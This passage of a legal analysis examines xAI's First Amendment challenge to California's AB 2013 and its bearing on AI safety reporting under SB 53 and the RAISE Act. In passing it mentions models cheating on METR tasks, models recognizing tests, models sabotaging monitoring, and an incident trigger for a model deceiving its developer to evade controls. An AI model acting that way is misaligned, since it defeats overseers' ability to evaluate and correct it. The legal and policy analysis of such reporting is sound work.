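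The judge then chose intermediate scrutiny over the more relaxed *Zauderer* review because the Supreme Court had hardly used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that he might be inclined to find that the summaries met the *Zauderer* test. According to the order, xAI had proposed *Zauderer* as the standard at this stage, so he applied a stricter test than xAI had asked for.

This part of the order is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley phone case, in which the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* applies even when a disclosure does not correct deception. Judge Bernal could more safely have relied on the difference between a notice that a shop gives a buyer and a document on a company's website.

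Under intermediate scrutiny, xAI argued that the information had no value to consumers. Judge Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from it. But he thought later evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help people make important decisions, or that the law goes further than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires.

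xAI can criticize that conclusion. Under intermediate scrutiny the state must justify its law, and the Supreme Court has held that this burden applies at the injunction stage too. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), a case about online pornography, it treated the challengers as likely to win because the government had not shown that their less restrictive alternatives would work less well. Judge Bernal counted the thin evidence against xAI. California's best answer is that *Stolfi* let Oregon rely on common sense to show that publishing facts informs buyers, so the state had little left to prove.

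### The arguments on appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the order was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It still wants strict scrutiny, which depends on the summaries not being commercial speech. (It also claims that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague, but a win on either ground would threaten other transparency laws less.)

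California answers that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product and that they help people compare systems and see where a system's biases and limits may come from. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting the state. They compare the summary to the ingredient list on a food package, and add that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets at the February hearing.

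xAI relies on the Supreme Court's description of commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and says that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The coalition points out that the Court wrote "usually defined" just before those words. It also argues that a motive requirement would exclude most compelled warnings, since no tobacco company wants to advertise the risks of smoking. Ninth Circuit precedent favors the coalition on both points, because *Stolfi* treated reports that drug makers did not want to write as commercial speech.

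xAI therefore tries to distinguish *Stolfi*, because Oregon published the drug makers' reports itself, whereas AB 2013 makes developers publish their own summaries. The coalition replies that the public sees the information either way. That is a fair reply for deciding whether a statement is commercial, since its subject does not change with the publisher. But the distinction has some support in the *Stolfi* opinion, and SB 53 is open to the same argument.

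xAI also compares AB 2013 to the content-moderation law in *X Corp.*, and relies mainly on the two topics that ask for purposes. The *X Corp.* panel had held that a company's reasons for its policies are not commercial speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology says that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is usually true, since most cleaning removes duplicates, errors or illegal images. It is less true of a developer that filters out certain news sources to change how its chatbot answers political questions, because an honest summary would reveal that choice. On the *Stolfi* majority's approach, though, a short and neutral phrase would probably satisfy the law.

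The dispute over bias is closer than Judge Bernal's order suggests. The phrase xAI quoted came from a lobby group, but a state Senate analysis of the bill also said that transparency helps to "identify and mitigate biases". California still makes a version of that argument. The coalition answers that bias here means a technical defect. A traffic model trained only on weekday journeys will be wrong about weekends, and a medical imaging model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. xAI cannot easily show that the legislature meant only political bias, and the text does not require a report on bias of any kind.

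xAI had a better target for this argument in Colorado. On 9 April 2026 it sued to block SB 24-205, which required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and imposed related disclosure and assessment duties. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports that xAI accused the state of making it change Grok's answers on contested subjects and disclose how it reduced bias. The federal Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, but its own complaint relied on the guarantee of equal protection. Colorado then joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the case, and a magistrate judge temporarily protected companies from penalties, as Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's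 xAI Seeks Injunction* explains. The state replaced the law with SB 26-189, which drops the bias-audit and disclosure duties and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). With those duties gone, the suit will probably never produce a ruling on whether they compelled speech unlawfully.

California's supporters in the Ninth Circuit also want the panel to replace Judge Bernal's test with a more lenient one. The coalition asks for *Zauderer* review. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argues for a relaxed standard for transparency laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate. According to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), AB 2013 meets that standard because it informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

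The institute says that people need this information "as both consumers and citizens". Their needs as citizens are a stronger reason to have transparency laws than to classify the disclosures as commercial speech, which courts have tied to customers and investors. Safety reports serve citizens more than buyers, so a panel that accepted the institute's whole argument would help SB 53 more than one that considered only customers.

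### What the judges asked

*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the panel appeared skeptical of xAI at the hearing. The judges cited the court's recent, binding rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure. The climate ruling, issued nine days before the hearing, let California require companies to disclose facts about their own operations. AB 2013 mostly requires such facts, since a developer holds its own datasets. A developer may not know who owns every web page it collected, but the law calls for "sources or owners", so naming the source should be enough.

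Judge Danielle Forrest also pressed California's lawyer at the hearing, asking where the state's power to demand information ends, according to a Reuters report that Popular AI cites. Judge Bernal's order sets little limit, because almost any fact about a company might help some customer make a decision. The list of twelve topics is also open-ended, so the state could in theory ask for more. California could cite the climate ruling to answer that the information must be factual and about the company's own business, and that the state cannot require the company to take a political position.

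### What each result would mean for safety reports

The best result for California would be a ruling that *Zauderer* review applies. That would extend the relaxed test to a document on a company's website, unconnected to any advertisement, label or point of sale. The basic facts that SB 53 requires with each new model would then be nearly safe from a First Amendment challenge. The ruling would do less to protect safety frameworks and risk summaries, which include predictions. A list of data sources is plainly factual, so the panel would have little reason to explain how the test treats predictions.

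A ruling for California under intermediate scrutiny seems more likely, because the majorities in *Stolfi* and *Sanchez* both applied that standard without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. Such a ruling would still help SB 53 by confirming that a disclosure can be commercial speech when the company must publish it itself. The benefit would be small if the panel relied only on the state's interest in helping customers choose a model. The coalition also put forward public health, child safety and privacy, and if the panel accepted those interests, states could more easily defend reports meant to protect the public.

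Even so, states would have to justify each new law with its own reasons and evidence. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that intermediate scrutiny gives companies a stronger basis to sue. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer on the coalition's brief, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably".

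The panel could also rule narrowly, agreeing with Judge Bernal that xAI had not proved enough for an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The panel would probably still have to find that the summaries are likely commercial speech, since strict scrutiny would otherwise apply. The case would then return to Judge Bernal, who has paused it during the appeal, and xAI could look for evidence that customers ignore the summaries. OpenAI's short disclosure would help both sides, since it suggests that complying is easy but also that a summary may tell a customer very little.

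A ruling that the summaries are not commercial speech would do the most damage to AI transparency laws. If strict scrutiny applies when a state asks where a company's data came from, a developer could argue that it must also apply when a state asks whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Sokhansanj notes that xAI's theory would also threaten ordinary disclosure rules in finance, environmental protection, and health and safety. Such a ruling is unlikely, because the panel cannot overrule *Stolfi* or *Sanchez*. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that joined the coalition's brief, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low", though he thought a win would have serious consequences.

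xAI could also win on a narrower ground. The panel might leave the ten factual topics alone and object only to the two that ask for purposes, on the theory that they compel a company to give its reasons. California could live with that result for AB 2013, because a summary without those two topics would still tell the public most of what the law was meant to reveal. It would be much worse for SB 53, whose safety frameworks consist largely of a company's explanations of how it approaches risk.

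## Are statements about catastrophic AI risk factual and uncontroversial?

Even if the Ninth Circuit extends *Zauderer* review to documents on a developer's website, that review covers only information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A model's release date is uncontroversial, but experts disagree sharply about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Courts have not settled whether such disagreement makes a statement controversial. Most of their guidance comes from cases about abortion, phones, cancer warnings and cigarettes.

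### How a notice about abortion changed the test

In *Zauderer*, the phrase "purely factual and uncontroversial" described what Ohio had required the lawyer to disclose. The Supreme Court made it a condition of the test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed clinics that offered pregnancy services to post a notice that the state provided free or low-cost care, including abortion, along with contact information. Centers that try to persuade women not to have abortions challenged the requirement.

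The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice had nothing to do with the clinics' own services and because it mentioned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice was accurate, so the controversy must have come from its subject. The Court did not define "uncontroversial" or say whether either reason alone would have been enough.

The notice failed even intermediate scrutiny. It applied only to clinics whose main purpose was family planning or pregnancy care, although California had nearly 1,000 community clinics that also served low-income patients. The state could have run its own advertising campaign instead.

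The Court also struck down a second notice, which required unlicensed centers to state that they had no medical license. This was a fact about the center itself, but the center had to include it in all its advertising, whatever the advertisement said. A requirement to disclose a fact can therefore still violate the First Amendment if it is too burdensome.

The first reason does not help an AI developer much, because a safety report concerns the developer's own model. The second helps if the "uncontroversial" requirement applies to the whole subject of AI risk.

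### The phone notice

Courts first considered what *NIFLA* meant for product safety in a case about mobile phones. Berkeley required shops to tell buyers that federal guidelines limit exposure to radio-frequency radiation, that carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more than those limits, and that the manual explained how to use the phone safely. The trade association CTIA sued and lost on appeal in 2017, but the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *NIFLA*.

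In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld the notice again, by two votes to one. Judge William Fletcher found each of its sentences literally true. He accepted that a true statement can still mislead, but thought this notice was mostly reassuring because it told buyers that phones had to meet a federal standard.

Judge Fletcher then read *NIFLA* narrowly, reasoning that a fact does not become controversial just because it can be connected to a controversial issue. He said the abortion notice failed because it "took sides in a heated political controversy" and made the clinics convey a message opposed to their mission. He acknowledged a real dispute about whether phone radiation is dangerous, but concluded that repeating a federal safety instruction did not make phone shops take a political side.

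This is the best precedent for a state that wants to require statements about an uncertain hazard. But a later panel could give less weight to the conclusion that scientific disagreement did not make the notice controversial, because nobody had argued that it did. CTIA had argued that the notice was misleading.

Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought Berkeley's notice made shops give false and misleading warnings about their products. CTIA's *Reply Brief* (2019), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, quoted her observation that the city had never "attempted to argue, let alone to prove" that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe. The federal regulator had said that exposure well above its limit should not be dangerous, because it had set the limit about 50 times below the level that harmed laboratory animals.

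### The cancer warnings

Two later Ninth Circuit panels gave scientific disagreement much more weight in cases about Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986. The law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to a chemical "known to the state to cause cancer".

Acrylamide forms in some foods during frying, roasting or baking. California listed it as a carcinogen in 1990 because it had caused cancer in rats and mice, but researchers had not clearly shown that it did so in people. In March 2022, a court panel blocked the state's cancer warning for acrylamide in food and drink. Broggi (2022), a lawyer who welcomed the ruling, writes in *This Blog Post May Cause Cancer In California* that the panel found the warning controversial because it took sides in a legitimate scientific debate. Reputable sources, including the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer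 Institute, did not see a significant risk.

The panel also found that the warning was not purely factual, because consumers would take "known" to mean that the food posed a risk to people, and California did not know that it did. Businesses could use their own wording instead, but they would lose the law's protection against private lawsuits and might need expensive testing and experts to defend themselves.

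The second case concerned glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic" based on limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and several foreign regulators disagreed. IARC had also assessed only whether glyphosate could cause cancer at some level of exposure (the hazard), not how likely it was to do so at the levels people actually encounter (the risk).

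In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit majority held that a warning of serious health effects is controversial if no strong scientific consensus supports it. California had offered several versions of the warning label for glyphosate, and the last reported both IARC's classification and the EPA's contrary view. The majority rejected that version too, because its overall message was still that glyphosate was unsafe.

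Judge Mary Schroeder dissented. She thought the majority should have asked whether the new label was accurate rather than what impression it left. She also thought an abortion case was a poor guide to consumer protection.

These cases are partly consistent with the phone ruling. Berkeley's notice described an existing federal guideline, while the first glyphosate warnings asserted that a chemical caused cancer. But the last glyphosate label also described what official bodies had concluded, and gave both sides, and the court still rejected it. A state therefore cannot be sure that a required disclosure will survive a First Amendment challenge because it attributes a disputed claim to someone else.

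### The Fifth Circuit's definitions

The clearest definitions of "factual" and "uncontroversial" come from the Fifth Circuit's decision in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had written eleven new cigarette warnings, each with a realistic picture of a disease or its effects. The warnings had to fill the top half of the front and back of each pack and a fifth of every advertisement. Tobacco companies argued that the pictures were provocative and open to several interpretations.

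Judge Jerry Smith defined "factual" information as claims that could be proven false and fair inferences from them. This excludes reactions and opinions that nobody could disprove. Under this definition a factual claim may be untrue, so a court considers its accuracy when deciding whether it is controversial. A factual claim is controversial if its truth is unsettled, if it has been overwhelmingly disproven, or if its subject is inherently a live and contentious political dispute.

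He also held that a company's dislike of a message does not make it controversial. If it did, states could never compel any disclosure, since a company that liked the message would presumably already be publishing it. He found that the tobacco companies had not questioned the science in good faith and that the pictures did not change the meaning of the accompanying text, so the warnings met the legal standard.

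The FDA still cannot enforce its graphic cigarette warnings. On 25 November 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the tobacco companies' appeal, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. The companies then pursued other claims, and on 18 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept the rule on hold because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA had required eleven. That decision rested on the statute and left the First Amendment ruling intact, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026).

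The Fifth Circuit also defines fact more broadly than the Ninth. It has held that a company's reason for buying back its own shares is purely factual, while the *X Corp.* panel treated a company's reasons for its moderation policies as opinion. In R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), the tobacco companies asked the Supreme Court to review the cigarette ruling, claiming that it conflicted with decisions of the D.C. and Ninth Circuits.

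### Three meanings of "controversial"

Courts have used "controversial" to describe at least three things: a politically divisive subject, a claim that scientists dispute, and a message that the speaker rejects. Which meaning a court applies matters a great deal for AI.

The political meaning of "controversial" comes directly from *NIFLA* and is the only one the court clearly accepted in the phone ruling. AI policy is politically contested, and AI companies have taken different sides on state safety laws. But people who disagree about whether to regulate AI can still agree on how a model performed in a test. The Ninth Circuit relied on a similar distinction in *Sanchez* when it let California require emissions figures despite the political dispute over climate change.

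The scientific meaning of "uncontroversial" is a greater threat to AI laws because evidence about a new technology is nearly always incomplete. Ninth Circuit judges must follow the glyphosate decision when they review a similar warning, and the Fifth Circuit's phrase about unsettled truth supports the same reading.

The Fifth Circuit held that a speaker's disagreement with a statement is not enough to make it controversial. In the Ninth Circuit, disagreement still carries some weight, since the majority in the glyphosate case noted that the sellers fundamentally disagreed with the warning. A developer would find this argument hard to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law prescribes the wording and a company can hardly object that it disagrees with its own assessment. A developer that considers the risk negligible may say so if it believes this and can defend it.

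Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may also be more suspicious of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works, though they admit this is not a formal rule. This would explain the cancer cases but not the cigarette warnings, which make the product look very harmful. The strength of the evidence explains the cigarette case better.

### Sorting AI safety statements

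The tests are easier to apply to particular statements than to "AI risk" in general. The table orders statements from plain fact to general opinion, using findings published about leading models in 2026.

| Statement | What people could dispute | Likely treatment in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's release date and languages | Nothing of substance | Factual and uncontroversial |
| Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | What the result implies, but not the count | Factual and uncontroversial |
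| GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Which scoring rule to use | Factual if the method is stated; a single required figure is open to attack |
| A model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon | Whether tests predict what would happen in practice | Partly inference, and probably controversial |
| The risk from misalignment is low | How to weigh the evidence, and what "low" means | Opinion |
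| Advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe | Nearly everything | Opinion and controversial; none of the three state laws requires it |

The second statement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It is close to a calorie count, because the institute ran the model on a task ten times and counted three successes, and anyone with the same model and test could try to show that the count was wrong. Without further argument, the result is weak evidence about real attacks. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and a simulated network may be easier or harder to break into than a real one. A state can require disclosure of the count and let readers debate what it means.

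METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to classify. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest.

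Each figure can be accurate under its own scoring rule, so a company that published all three and explained the rules would be reporting facts. But a law that required a single number for the time horizon would make the company judge whether cheating shows ability. If the state chose the rule instead, a company could argue that "270 hours" without an explanation of the method misleads readers, as the word "known" did on the acrylamide label. The state could answer that companies already report emissions under a prescribed standard, which the Ninth Circuit allowed.

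Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk as low is an opinion, even though it rests on evidence. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. To rate the risk, the company has to combine test results, its confidence in its monitoring, and a guess about how the model would behave in untested situations. No single finding could prove the rating false, because "low" has no agreed threshold. A company could make the rating more factual by attaching a probability, such as less than 1 percent a year, but nobody could check that forecast until long afterwards, if at all.

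A safety rating might fare better under the Fifth Circuit's definition, because it includes fair inferences from facts. But in a case about booksellers rating books for sexual content, the same court warned that the government may not make a company weigh many factors that depend on community standards to work out what it must say. A safety rating also requires weighing many factors, but the standards are mostly technical, so a court could rule either way.

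### Does expert disagreement make every statement controversial?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. A company challenging a safety law would cite that report alongside the glyphosate decision. The glyphosate warning was based on a formal IARC classification, but the majority still found it controversial because most regulators disagreed with IARC. There is no comparable classification for AI catastrophe and even less agreement about it, so a warning that a model poses such a risk seems more likely to be found controversial.

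The company could also argue that the state's headings assume some danger. SB 53 makes a large developer discuss "catastrophic risk" as the legislature defined it, and readers may conclude from the report's existence that the product is dangerous. The glyphosate majority judged a label by its overall message, and the *X Corp.* panel objected to making companies describe their practices in the state's language.

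The state has a good argument that much of a safety report is factual and uncontroversial. Experts who disagree about the chance of losing control of AI can agree on how often a model completed a test. The same international report also records that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, a fact that does not depend on who is right about losing control. In the phone ruling, Judge Fletcher refused to call a fact controversial merely because it touched a disputed subject, which supports treating each statement separately.

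Proposition 65 required sellers to give a warning written by the state, which made them vouch for one side of a scientific dispute. SB 53 instead asks each developer for its own conclusion, so one may call a risk low while another calls a similar risk serious. If disagreement among experts were enough to make a statement controversial, Anthropic's reassuring rating would be as controversial as an alarming one. That makes little sense if the requirement that compelled statements be uncontroversial is meant to stop states from imposing their side of an argument.

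The state's answer is weaker for the risk ratings themselves. Letting developers choose their own conclusions does not make those conclusions factual, and *Zauderer* requires a disclosure to be both factual and uncontroversial. In *NetChoice*, businesses also wrote the assessments in their own words, and the panel still refused to apply *Zauderer*. The better view is therefore that expert disagreement does not disqualify test results from *Zauderer* review but does disqualify overall judgments of danger, which probably would not have qualified anyway because they are opinions.

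A state that loses under that standard can still win the case. The glyphosate majority still treated the warning as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. California failed that test partly because it made sellers warn of a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*. A state defending an AI law can argue that it has a different aim, to learn what developers have found out about an uncertain danger, and that it doesn't need to prove the danger first.

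If a state had to wait for a strong consensus before requiring any disclosure, it could not require the tentative information that people want while the evidence is still developing. The first federal cigarette warning, for example, said only that smoking "may be hazardous" when Congress required it in 1965. In 1969 Congress changed the wording to say that the Surgeon General had determined that smoking was dangerous, and by 1984 the labels named particular diseases.

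### Would reporting test results be enough?

A state could avoid most of this dispute by requiring developers to disclose only their own test results. A statement such as "The model completed 3 of 10 attempts" remains true whether AI turns out to be catastrophic or harmless. It also describes the company's own product and past events, the kind of information that did best in the climate case.

Even a true result can mislead if the test was weak. A model that fails every weapons question may have lacked the right tools or instructions, or may have recognized that it was being tested. The state would want the developer to explain how much confidence the result deserves, which would again require some judgment. A short description of the method, including details such as the number of attempts, the tools available and whether safeguards were switched off, would give readers much of what they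 need without requiring a rating from the developer.

Developers also have more freedom to add context than the companies in the warning cases. Shops in Berkeley could print extra information beside the notice, and Judge Fletcher counted that in the city's favor. Food companies that departed from the standard acrylamide warning risked a lawsuit. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers write the entire document, so they can say that a test exaggerates the danger.

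A state would have less success rewording an opinion as a fact about the company. It might argue that "Anthropic rates the risk as low" is a checkable fact, because Anthropic either gave that rating or did not. The *X Corp.* panel rejected a similar argument when it held that a company's existing policies on hate speech and misinformation still revealed its opinions. A developer would not have to give a rating if the law asked only for tests and results, but the present laws also require large developers to give their own assessments of the risk.

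A law that required developers to report only test results would be easier to defend but less useful. Developers choose their own tests under the present laws, so a company that ran few would have little to report. To get comparable figures, a state would have to prescribe the tests, as California did when it adopted a standard method for counting emissions. The figures would then be factual, but companies could still dispute whether the tests measure catastrophic risk.

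## Do reports filed only with a regulator, including incident reports, get less protection?

Besides public disclosures, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require some filings that go only to officials: summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, and reports of critical safety incidents. States can argue that these filings barely burden speech because they don't require the company to tell the public anything. The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this argument in 2011, in a case about a hedge fund. But in a 2021 case about charities' donors, the Supreme Court gave no weight to the fact that the donor information went only to officials. The Ninth Circuit relied on that decision in *NetChoice*.

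### A hedge fund's filing with the SEC

The D.C. Circuit's *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011) concerned a federal rule that requires investment managers who control at least $100 million in securities to file a quarterly form. The form lists each holding, the number of shares and their market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes the forms unless it exempts a manager or agrees to keep the information confidential.

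Full Value bought shares in companies and then pressed their managers for changes. It feared that publishing its positions would drive up the price of a target's shares before it had bought enough of them. In October 2006 it asked the SEC to keep its positions secret, but it withheld the details that the SEC needs to judge such a request, including the fund's investment strategy and how publication would hurt the fund. The SEC refused in 2010. The fund then claimed that the law violated the First Amendment both by making it speak to the public and by making it speak to the SEC.

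Judge Janice Rogers Brown, writing for the panel, declined to decide the claim about publication because the SEC might still keep the holdings secret. She rejected the claim about the filing itself, reasoning that the SEC was the fund's "only audience" and that the law was not a disguised attempt to manipulate public debate. She compared the filing to an income tax return and asked only whether it was a "rational means" of deciding which managers deserved confidentiality, a test about as lenient as *Zauderer* review.

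This opinion would be useful to a state defending its AI law for two reasons. The SEC wanted an account of the fund's strategy and reasons as well as figures, so the court applied mild review to more than plain data. Judge Brown was also skeptical of compelled disclosure, and three years later she argued in the meat-labeling case that *Zauderer* should apply only to deceptive advertising.

However, she relied partly on the special treatment that courts give securities regulation. The filing was also part of a request to the government for secrecy, and a manager who did not want secrecy did not have to explain its strategy. An AI developer that must report an incident has not made any such request. The Supreme Court declined to hear the fund's case (Stride, 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*), but that does not mean it agreed with the ruling, and courts outside Washington,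 D.C. do not have to follow it.

### The donor lists

California required charities that raise money in the state to give its Attorney General a copy of a federal tax schedule naming their major donors. The Attorney General said the lists would help the state fight fraud and promised to keep them confidential. Two charities refused to file complete copies, saying that donors would give less and might face reprisals. The New York Times reported that in 2015 the challengers found about 1,800 of the supposedly confidential forms on the state's website. Officials said the disclosures were inadvertent and that they had corrected them and tightened security.

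The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. The official summary in Justia's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) describes the test, exacting scrutiny. A disclosure requirement must be substantially related and narrowly tailored to a sufficiently important government interest, but it does not have to be the least restrictive means of serving that interest. Exacting scrutiny is therefore easier to pass than strict scrutiny and much harder to pass than *Zauderer* review. The Court developed it for laws that make people reveal whom they associate with or support, such as campaign finance rules.

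The Court accepted that California's interest in preventing charity fraud was important, but found a "dramatic mismatch" between that interest and the lists. Investigators did not use them to open cases. When the state needed a donor's name, it could send the charity a subpoena or an audit letter, and it had no good evidence that these methods worked less well. The state's real reason for collecting every list in advance was convenience, which could not justify the burden on donors.

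The Court added that the state's decision not to publish the lists made no difference, because the injury came from donors' fear of being identified, and a donor may fear officials or a leak as much as publication. It also did not matter that some donors were happy to be known or that the IRS already had their names.

Six justices agreed that the law had to be narrowly tailored, but they disagreed on the test. Only Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that chose exacting scrutiny over strict scrutiny (Howe 2021, *Divided court invalidates California donor disclosure rules*). Justice Thomas would have applied strict scrutiny, and Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch saw no need to choose because the requirement failed both tests. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision made reporting and disclosure rules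 in general an easy target.

Her warning is stronger than the decision supports. The donor case protects freedom of association, and a company's account of a security breach does not expose anyone's political allegiances. The closest parallel in the AI laws is New York's ownership statement, which requires a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. But investors usually buy a stake to make money, so a company would find it hard to show that the statement deters political association.

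### The Ninth Circuit's answer in NetChoice

California made the confidentiality argument when it defended its children's privacy law, which required the state to keep companies' impact assessments secret. Judge Smith replied that the state had cited no authority explaining why secrecy would make the First Amendment "wholly inapplicable". Citing the donor case, he wrote that the First Amendment may apply even when a company has to disclose speech only to the government.

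That answer settles that a confidential report can trigger First Amendment review, but not how strict the review should be. A state defending an AI law could concede that review applies and argue for a milder standard, citing *Full Value* and the tax cases that Judge Brown relied on. The *Stolfi* majority's preferred rule, which would reserve strict scrutiny for filings with a political or ideological message, also points toward milder review.

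The rest of *NetChoice* makes this argument harder. The panel applied strict scrutiny even though the assessments were confidential, and it objected that secrecy kept the public uninformed. A later panel could say that this objection applied to a law meant to inform parents and children, whereas an emergency agency needs warnings for its own use.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

The California legislature first planned to make public companies' assessments of the risks of using their models internally. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), late amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries in response to opposition. The committee explained that the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model, but transparency reports cover only released models.

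Keeping a summary of internal-use risk confidential reduces the burden on the developer but removes the state's best argument for intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit classified drug-price reports and emissions data as commercial speech because buyers or investors could use them, and no buyer or investor will see a confidential summary. Unless a court gives weight to the limited audience, the developer can argue that strict scrutiny applies because the summary is a compelled opinion with no link to a transaction.

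If a court chose exacting scrutiny instead, the state could distinguish the donor lists fairly easily. California collected them from charities across the state, while the summaries come from perhaps a dozen companies. The state could also ask a charity for its list whenever it became suspicious. It is much less likely to become suspicious of a model that nobody outside the company has used, so a subpoena is a poor substitute for a regular report. A challenger would answer that SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, which gives the state another way to find out.

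California's weak point is its use of the summaries. In AGORA's copy, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports but does not require it to review the summaries. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the act does not list them among the documents that the office may share with the Legislature or the federal government. In the donor case, the Court faulted California for collecting information that its investigators did not rely on. The state would have a much stronger case if it could show that the office reads the summaries and acts on them, for example by asking a company about a model that had tried to evade monitoring.

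New York's office has more explicit power to use what it receives. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government agencies, including the state's Attorney General. This power to share makes the summaries easier to justify as a regulatory tool, but also makes them more likely to reach people the developer did not expect.

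Both states have kept the burden low. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company only has to summarize work it has already done, though its published framework must explain how it approaches internal-use risk, and it must follow that framework. The *X Corp.* panel thought it made little difference that a company had to report only positions it already held, but those positions concerned hate speech and misinformation. An estimate of whether a model could sabotage the company's own monitoring is uncertain and partly a matter of opinion, but it has little political content.

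### How confidential the filings are

California's Legislature exempted these filings from the state's public-records law because it thought publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies of incident reports sent to the Legislature or the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets.

An exemption usually lets an agency refuse a request but does not by itself forbid the agency to release a document. The instruction to limit access covers only reports on internal use. Before passing on incident reports, the state must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but it may still pass them on.

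The states will also publish their own reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the Legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. New York's reports begin in January 2028. Both states must combine the information, remove names and leave out trade secrets. These reports are the government's own speech, so they raise much less First Amendment concern than ordering a developer to publish.

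Removing names may not hide much in such a small industry. If the state receives one report in a year, and newspapers have already covered an AI company's security failure, readers can guess which company filed it. A developer could then argue that the filing is not really confidential. The argument would be weak if the state published only the number and type of incidents, and stronger if it described them.

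New York's office may also write rules that require developers to report or publish more, including information gathered after an incident. If a rule made incident reports public, the state could no longer argue that they reach only a limited audience. *Full Value* suggests that a developer could not challenge publication in advance, because the court would wait until the office had decided to publish.

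### Which events trigger an incident report

The statutes define a critical safety incident through four triggers, three of which depend on harm that has already happened. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a late amendment narrowed California's definition in this way by limiting certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The fourth trigger, for deception by a model, still depends on a judgment about risk.

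| Trigger | Event | Judgment required |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to model weights, or changes or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | Whether the access caused the injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results | Whether the model materially contributed to the harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | What counts as losing control, and whether it caused the injury |
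| A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | The deception itself; no injury necessary | Whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

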